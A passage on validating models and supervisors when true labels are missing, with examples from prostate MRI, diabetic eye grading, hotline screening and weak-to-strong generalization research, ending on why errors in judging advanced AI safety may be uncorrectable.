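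Repeating an analysis only on patients who had the definitive test looks similar but is a weaker check. *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, which evaluates a measure taken from prostate MRI scans, counted men without a biopsy as free of significant cancer if they had low-risk scans and PSA values. It also repeated the analysis on only the 1,392 men with a biopsy. This shows whether the results depend on that assumption, but it leaves out the men whose status is unknown.

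Researchers could also use later outcomes. Nobody can look up the true grade of a diabetic eye, but after five years researchers could see which patients had lost sight and whether the doctors' grades or the network's had predicted it better. Treatment complicates the comparison. If doctors treat the eyes they grade as severe, and the treatment works, few of those patients will lose sight, and a network that graded the same eyes as mild will appear to have been right. The test also takes years, and by then developers will probably have replaced the network.

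Researchers could get more from the same outcomes by studying the cases where the network and the doctors disagree. Among patients whose photographs doctors graded as mild, they could compare those the network graded higher with the rest. More sight loss in the first group would suggest that the network detects something the doctors' grade leaves out, much as patients whom the Mayo network seemed to flag wrongly were more likely to develop a weak heart later. The two groups should be similar in age and in how long they have had diabetes, because otherwise the network may only have recognised the older patients. A positive result would support the claim that the network adds to the doctors' prediction of blindness, but it would not show that the network is right about any one photograph or that it applies the grades as doctors intend them.

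Some researchers propose trusting experts where they agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) deals with calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to look into the call. Its method combines the observed outcomes with the decisions on which experts are consistent. In simulations with selective labels, the method gave the best results in all cases except the one where it is known to fail. It is a reasonable way to fill gaps if consistent experts are usually right, but it can't detect errors that experts share, because experts who share an error are also consistent.

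The last reply is to run the hidden-answer test on many tasks that differ in the ways people worry about, such as difficulty, how much feedback the experts receive and how far they share errors. If the method works on all of them, such differences between the test tasks and the expert-only task matter less. If it gets steadily worse as shared errors increase, researchers could estimate how well it would work on a new task from the share of errors the experts have in common. But they would need hard labels to measure that share, and the new task has none. Difficulty and feedback are easier to judge without such labels.

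The results so far are mixed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions a strong model can already answer, so that developers use the weak supervisor's labels only for the others. After training on one set of science questions, the classifier carried over to some degree to other science questions, reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a similar tool that learns when to trust the weak supervisor. It worked reliably on new data from the same domain and less well in a different one. The difference between two question-answering domains is presumably small compared with the difference between judging a patient's sex and judging whether a research programme is sound.

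The number of test tasks can also give a false sense of security. If a method succeeds on 20 tasks out of 20, its true failure rate on tasks of that sort could still be as high as 14%, since a method with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. That limit applies only to tasks drawn from the same pool, and all 20 had an answer that someone could record. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that ten safety research papers reaching the same conclusion count for much less than ten independent pieces of evidence if they all rely on one untested assumption.

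They still recommend tests of this kind, in two forms that come closer to the real problem. One uses tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. The other uses research questions that scientists settled after the model's training data ended, so the answer is known but the model has not read it. They also think a better theory of how skills carry over, or better ways of helping people judge hard answers, could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

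How much these checks must establish depends on the consequences of a wrong inference. If a hospital adopts a network that grades diabetic eye disease badly, some patients will be harmed, but their later loss of sight can expose the error and doctors can stop using the network. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if people wrongly judged an advanced AI system to be safe, they might not get the chance to correct the mistake, so they couldn't rely on seeing the method fail before they got it right.
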